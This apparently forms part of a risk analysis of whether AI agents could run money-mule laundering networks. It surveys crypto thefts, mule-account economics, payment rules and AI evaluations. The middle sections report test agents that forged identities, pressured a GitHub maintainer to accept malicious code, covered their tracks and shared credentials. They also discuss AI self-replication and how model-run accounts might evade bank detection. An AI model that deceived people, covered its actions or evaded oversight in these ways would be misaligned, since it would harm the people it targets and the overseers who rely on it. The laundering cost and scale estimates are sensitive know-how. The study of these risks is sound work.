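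In cryptocurrency, how much stolen money thieves can still use depends on the coin. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Some of it was in dollar tokens, which their issuers can freeze in any wallet. Tether and Circle, two of these issuers, froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main theft, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The thieves still had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

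Splitting money among many wallets gives little protection if one company can block them all. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Elliptic soon traced the stolen funds across 12,000 wallets and put the frozen total at $2.85 billion. *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto* (Sinkewicz, 2026) puts it at more than $2.7 billion. Both figures are over 40% of the amount stolen, whereas less than 4% was frozen in the Bybit theft, even though the Binance money was spread over more wallets.

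Some thieves seem to wait before spending what they steal. Global Ledger (2026), another analysis firm, examined 255 cryptocurrency thefts from 2025 and found that the first transfer came within two seconds in the fastest case, but about half the money stolen across all the thefts, $1.97 billion, remained unspent. This is hard to reconcile with MSMT's finding that the Bybit thieves had cashed out everything. If both findings are right, roughly four-fifths of the money stolen in that year's other thefts was still unspent. This may be partly because some of the unspent coins now belong to brokers who have already paid the thieves for them.

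The Binance thieves also waited to move their largest holdings. By 7 November they had converted about $175 million of other stolen assets into bitcoin but had not moved their original bitcoin or most of their ether, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). At $7 million a day, they would need almost a year to cash out $2.4 billion.

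## What changes if an AI runs the accounts

Running a thousand bank accounts takes a lot of office work, such as tracking how much each account has sent that day, which mules have stopped answering and which banks have begun to ask questions. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out many steps on its own, can do most of this work cheaply. But it can't supply a thousand legal identities, and banks open accounts for identified people and companies.

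### The work an AI can take over

In the 2023 European sweep, police found one recruiter for every 23 mules. The number of mules per recruiter may be that low partly because mules need so much attention. The Zeus recruiters, for example, tested new mules for days or weeks. An AI agent can hold hundreds of conversations at once, at any hour, and keep notes on all of them. CYBERA's AI personas already do this with scammers.

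FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 survey of future risks, includes a scenario in which AI agents recruit and manage mules. The agents send many small payments through hundreds of mule accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through gambling and gaming sites. The AI in this scenario runs more accounts than a person could, but if it moves $3 million a month through 300 accounts, each account handles $10,000, about the Indore average.

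The Mumbai recruiter kept $100 to $160 per account, so an AI recruiter might save roughly that much, or around 1% of the money if each account moves $11,000. A group that pays a laundering network like QQAAZZ up to 50% of the money might save much more, although that fee also covers the accounts and the risk of losing them.

An AI still needs a person to visit a branch when a bank requires it, or to use a cash machine. It also can't make accounts age faster, though it can keep a thousand of them open while it waits. Age matters because detectors like OCBC's use it and some banks give new customers lower limits.

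An AI could hire people to do what it can't, but they would have to trust it. In the British survey, 80% of money-moving activities began with a request from someone the mule knew. An AI can pose as an employer or an online friend, but it has no relatives or classmates to ask.

### Tests of identity checks

In April 2025, *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven leading AI models on skills that an AI would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. One task was to get past a simple identity check by fabricating an identity card and a matching selfie. The models failed this task completely, often because they tried to draw the card from scratch.

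The same models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a suitable computer from a cloud company or sending cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI concluded that the models would struggle to use ordinary banks "without human enablers". But it expected the identity-check results to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the test.

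AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, fits that expectation. It covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These rates are averages across several skills, so they don't show how often the models passed the identity check. The tasks were also simpler than their real-world equivalents, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed at the whole sequence outside a test.

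Models have improved a great deal since then. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no post announcing a newer score on these tasks, but one post reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every few months. A current model would probably do much better on the simple check from 2025. A real bank can make its check harder, though, by comparing the photo with a government record or asking the customer to visit.

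### The July 2026 incident

AI agents have since created false identities without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, giving the agents access to the open internet and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

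In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

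Another Mythos 5 agent posted its own GitHub login where other agents on the same test could find it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It then left instructions for working together, and AISI found that later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or not to, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI could not establish how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. One agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. The incident is strong evidence that current models can create and share accounts on their own initiative, but because the conditions were unusual, it is weak evidence about how often they would do so in ordinary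 use.

None of these were bank accounts. Anyone can open a GitHub account without proving who they are, so these accounts are close to the free identities in Douceur's networks. If GitHub closes one, its owner loses little and can open another. A bank, however, checks who its customers are, and when it closes an account, the owner may be unable to withdraw the money in it.

Sharing a login is also riskier at a bank than on GitHub. The next agent could use the GitHub login as soon as it found it, but a bank may notice that a customer suddenly has a new device and new payees, and hold the payments.

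### Faked photographs and real account holders

Criminals have used AI to get past banks' identity checks. In April 2025 Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had allegedly used at least 21 lost identity cards to apply for 44 bank accounts. The banks opened 30, according to AI Incident Database's *Hong Kong Syndicate Allegedly Used AI-Generated Facial Composites to Open Bank Accounts* (2025). In half of the successful applications, the group used AI to merge a fraudster's face with the cardholder's. In the other half, it simply replaced the photo on the card, so AI wasn't always necessary.

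About HK$1.2 million ($155,000) in laundered money passed through the accounts, or roughly $5,200 each. At that rate, laundering $100 million would take more than 19,000 accounts. With 21 cards for every 30 accounts, someone would still have to find about 13,600 lost identity cards, even though an AI can alter a photo in seconds.

Some groups have opened more accounts per identity. In an earlier Hong Kong case, six people allegedly used cards stolen from at least eight citizens to open 54 accounts, nearly seven for each victim, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*. Lenders were harder to fool than the banks that opened the accounts, and granted only four of up to 90 loan applications.

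Francis Fong, a Hong Kong technology expert, told the South China Morning Post that banks had no official record of residents' faces to compare with the photos. A forged card and a selfie could pass because they matched each other. Access to official photos would help banks even against a perfect forgery. FATF reports that authorities are encouraging "liveness checks", which test whether a real person is in front of the camera.

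A much larger case still relied on recruited people to receive the money. Hong Kong police said in October 2025 that a group had used AI-altered identity cards to open accounts and apply for loans, then transferred the proceeds to 18 "stooge" accounts held by recruits, the South China Morning Post reported. The case involved more than HK$190 million ($24.5 million). If all of it went through the stooge accounts, each carried about $1.4 million on average, far more than the Nagpur average. Fifteen of the 22 people arrested were stooge account holders.

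### Whether copies expose one another

If copies of one model run every account, the accounts may behave alike. The copies might send payments at similar intervals or respond to a blocked payment in the same way. A bank that learned the pattern from one account could look for it in others.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents follow similar paths. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated another incident from July 2026, in which agents found an unsanctioned message board and then joined an attack on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. METR illustrated "a typical trajectory" with quotations from different agents. But the agents had found the same message board, which may explain the similarity better than the model does.

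By contrast, copies of the same model did not all behave alike in the AISI incident, where about four in five Mythos 5 runs involved no unsanctioned action. Some of that variation must have come from differences in the tasks and instructions. Neither incident involved bank accounts, and there seems to be no published test of whether a bank could recognise accounts run by copies of one model.

An AI might also be better than a person at making accounts look different from each other. Someone who runs a hundred accounts by hand is likely to fall into routines, because inventing a hundred separate lives is tedious. FATF warns that launderers could in future train models to imitate ordinary customers' payments. They would first have to steal or buy a large set of real payment records, which banks already have.

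Varied behaviour also doesn't hide every link. FATF's warning signs include several customers using the same device, internet addresses that don't fit the customer's profile, and money that leaves immediately after it arrives. The AI company might also notice the link between accounts, because an operator who uses one company's model for every account sends all of that activity through the company's systems. An operator could avoid this by downloading a model and running it independently. AISI estimated in December 2025 that downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

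The more accounts a network has, the better it has to hide the links between them. Suppose, as before, that a bank flags 5% of the network's accounts each day, and that each flag has some chance of exposing each of the other accounts. The table shows the share of accounts that survive the first day.

| Accounts in the network | 10% chance of exposing each other account | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
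|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 58% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.6% | 58% |

If a network grows tenfold, its links must be ten times harder to find for it to have the same chance of surviving. An AI that easily varies its behaviour could therefore help a network of 1,000 accounts a lot but still leave one of 10,000 exposed.

Banks use AI too. FATF describes a bank that became suspicious of a company's payments and asked for photos of its premises. The bank's software found that the background of the photos closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. If a forger reuses material, a bank can therefore link accounts that have never paid each other.

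AI could also relieve the shortage of investigators. The bank that would have needed 2,300 analysts to check its alerts in a week would need about 230 if AI did nine-tenths of the work. But nearly two-thirds of those alerts were false, so an AI that checked them poorly could quickly freeze thousands of legitimate accounts.

### Payment rules for AI agents in 2026

Most of the rules that apply to an AI agent paying openly on a customer's behalf predate such agents. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for payment disputes, found that no law in force in the US, the EU or Britain in November 2026 specifically covered purchases by AI agents. Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what the agent's provider does.

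In Britain and the EU, customers usually have to confirm an electronic payment in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. The law firm Ashurst says this requirement also applies when an AI agent starts the payment. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, thinks the requirement is poorly suited to agents that make many payments on their own. Someone with a thousand accounts would have to control a second proof of identity for each one, as well as a password.

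Britain's FCA said in March that it would consider whether agent payments needed new rules, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). In its November guidance, the FCA asks firms to work out how they will recognise an agent and know what the customer has allowed it to do. Firms should also consider whether to accept an agent's payments at all, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026).

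The American banks JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab block unauthorised outside AI agents from moving customers' money, according to *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026). Schwab reported a double-digit number of attempts a week. That is very few for a company with millions of customers, so either hardly anyone tries or Schwab misses many attempts.

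India has set some of the clearest limits. Its instant-payment network, UPI, lets customers delegate payments to a linked device. Each device can spend up to Rs 5,000 ($53) per payment and Rs 15,000 ($158) a month, and only at Indian merchants, according to Mondaq. Spending $1 million a month would take about 6,300 devices. Since a device can't pay another person, a mule network couldn't use delegated payments to move money between its accounts.

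The operator of UPI is also planning a system for AI agents. It may build on a feature that lets customers set money aside for later purchases, which many institutions limit to 10,000 rupees ($105) for up to 90 days, according to PaymentsJournal. The limits for agents were still undecided when the Free Press Journal described the proposal.

All these rules work best when the agent identifies itself. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that banks built their defences for humans, not for agents that use a customer's own login. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that even when an agent identifies itself, a bank may see what it spent but not what the customer authorised. An agent that doesn't identify itself and uses a mule's login and phone may look just like the mule, but it still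 gets only the mule's limits.

### Accounts needed for three sums

A rough estimate shows where an AI would make the most difference. It assumes that each account costs $1,580, the highest price police reported in Indore, and moves between $11,000 and $110,000 before it closes, roughly the range between the Indore and Nagpur averages. A harder case assumes that accounts cost twice as much and move half as much money because banks close them sooner.

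| Sum to move | Accounts | Cost of accounts | Accounts in the harder case | Cost in the harder case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10–90 | $14,000–$140,000 | 20–180 | $57,000–$570,000 |
| $100 million | 900–9,000 | $1.4–14 million | 1,800–18,000 | $5.7–57 million |
| $10 billion | 90,000–900,000 | $140 million–$1.4 billion | 180,000–1.8 million | $570 million–$5.7 billion |

The accounts cost between 1.4% and 14% of the money in the first case, and between 5.7% and 57% in the harder case. At $160 per account, the lowest price in the Indore reports, the first range would fall to between 0.15% and 1.5%. If banks also block 15% of the money, as in India's reported fraud, a group has to start with about $118 million to end up with $100 million, and it needs 18% more accounts.

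A few people can run the 10 to 90 accounts needed for $1 million, so an AI would save them some work but wouldn't change what is possible. An AI would probably help most at $100 million, where a group would need about 40 to 390 recruiters if each managed 23 mules. It could do much of the recruiters' work, and it would have fewer reasons than they do to steal the money or talk to the police.

Suppose the group spreads the $100 million over a year and an account lasts 24 days on average, as CYBERA's data suggested. It would need about 60 to 590 accounts open at a time and would have to replace 17 to 170 of them a week. An AI could easily keep track of that turnover, but each replacement would still need an identity that a bank accepts.

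To move $10 billion in a year, the group would need 1,700 to 17,000 new accounts every week. The year's total would equal 3% to 28% of all the mule accounts that India's crime centre had shared by June 2026. Buying that many accounts would probably raise their price, an effect not included in the table. The group would also attract far more attention from banks and police than the groups behind these averages, and it would still need brokers or sellers who could handle that much money.

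False identities could ease this constraint if an AI learned to produce them reliably and cheaply. The estimate would then depend mostly on how quickly banks found the accounts. The first Hong Kong group succeeded with 68% of its applications, but it started with real people's cards. Banks could also respond to widespread forgery by requiring more customers to appear in person.

### One business account or many small purchases

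A lawful company doesn't need thousands of accounts to move large sums. At FedNow's cap of $10 million per payment, $10 billion takes 1,000 payments, which can all come from one account if the company's bank allows it. But the bank knows who owns the company, can ask where the money came from and can freeze all of it at once.

Companies are giving AI agents this kind of access. Financial-technology firms are building company cards that let an agent make a single purchase or spend a recurring budget, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). An agent can stay within the card's limit and still buy something the company never approved, and the company won't know to cancel the card until someone notices the purchase.

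Misusing one large account can be easier than running many small ones. FATF describes a case in which criminals used AI to fake a video conference with a firm's senior executives and told its finance chief to transfer $25 million. At the averages above, moving that much would take about 230 to 2,300 mule accounts. The criminals got it out of the company by deceiving one person with access to a large account, although the authorities later froze part of the money.

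An operator who makes many small purchases doesn't need to gather the money in one account. For example, 200 accounts that can each spend $5,000 a day can together buy $1 million of computing time in a day by paying cloud companies directly.

Using the computers is harder than obtaining them. AISI's later tests found that models were better at obtaining computing power than at copying themselves onto it and keeping their access. Rented computers spread over 200 accounts can handle many separate jobs but are less useful for one large job in which the machines must constantly exchange data. A cloud company may also notice that many of its new customers behave alike, and it can then close all their accounts.

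When the seller accepts cryptocurrency, the bank's limit no longer applies to such purchases. The law firm Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* points out that cryptocurrency suits very small payments at any hour, and that developers can write spending limits into the code. But an operator who wants to avoid limits can leave them out. The seller's capacity is still a constraint. Spending $10 billion at $5,000 each time would take two million purchases, and few sellers could supply that much computing time without asking who was buying it.
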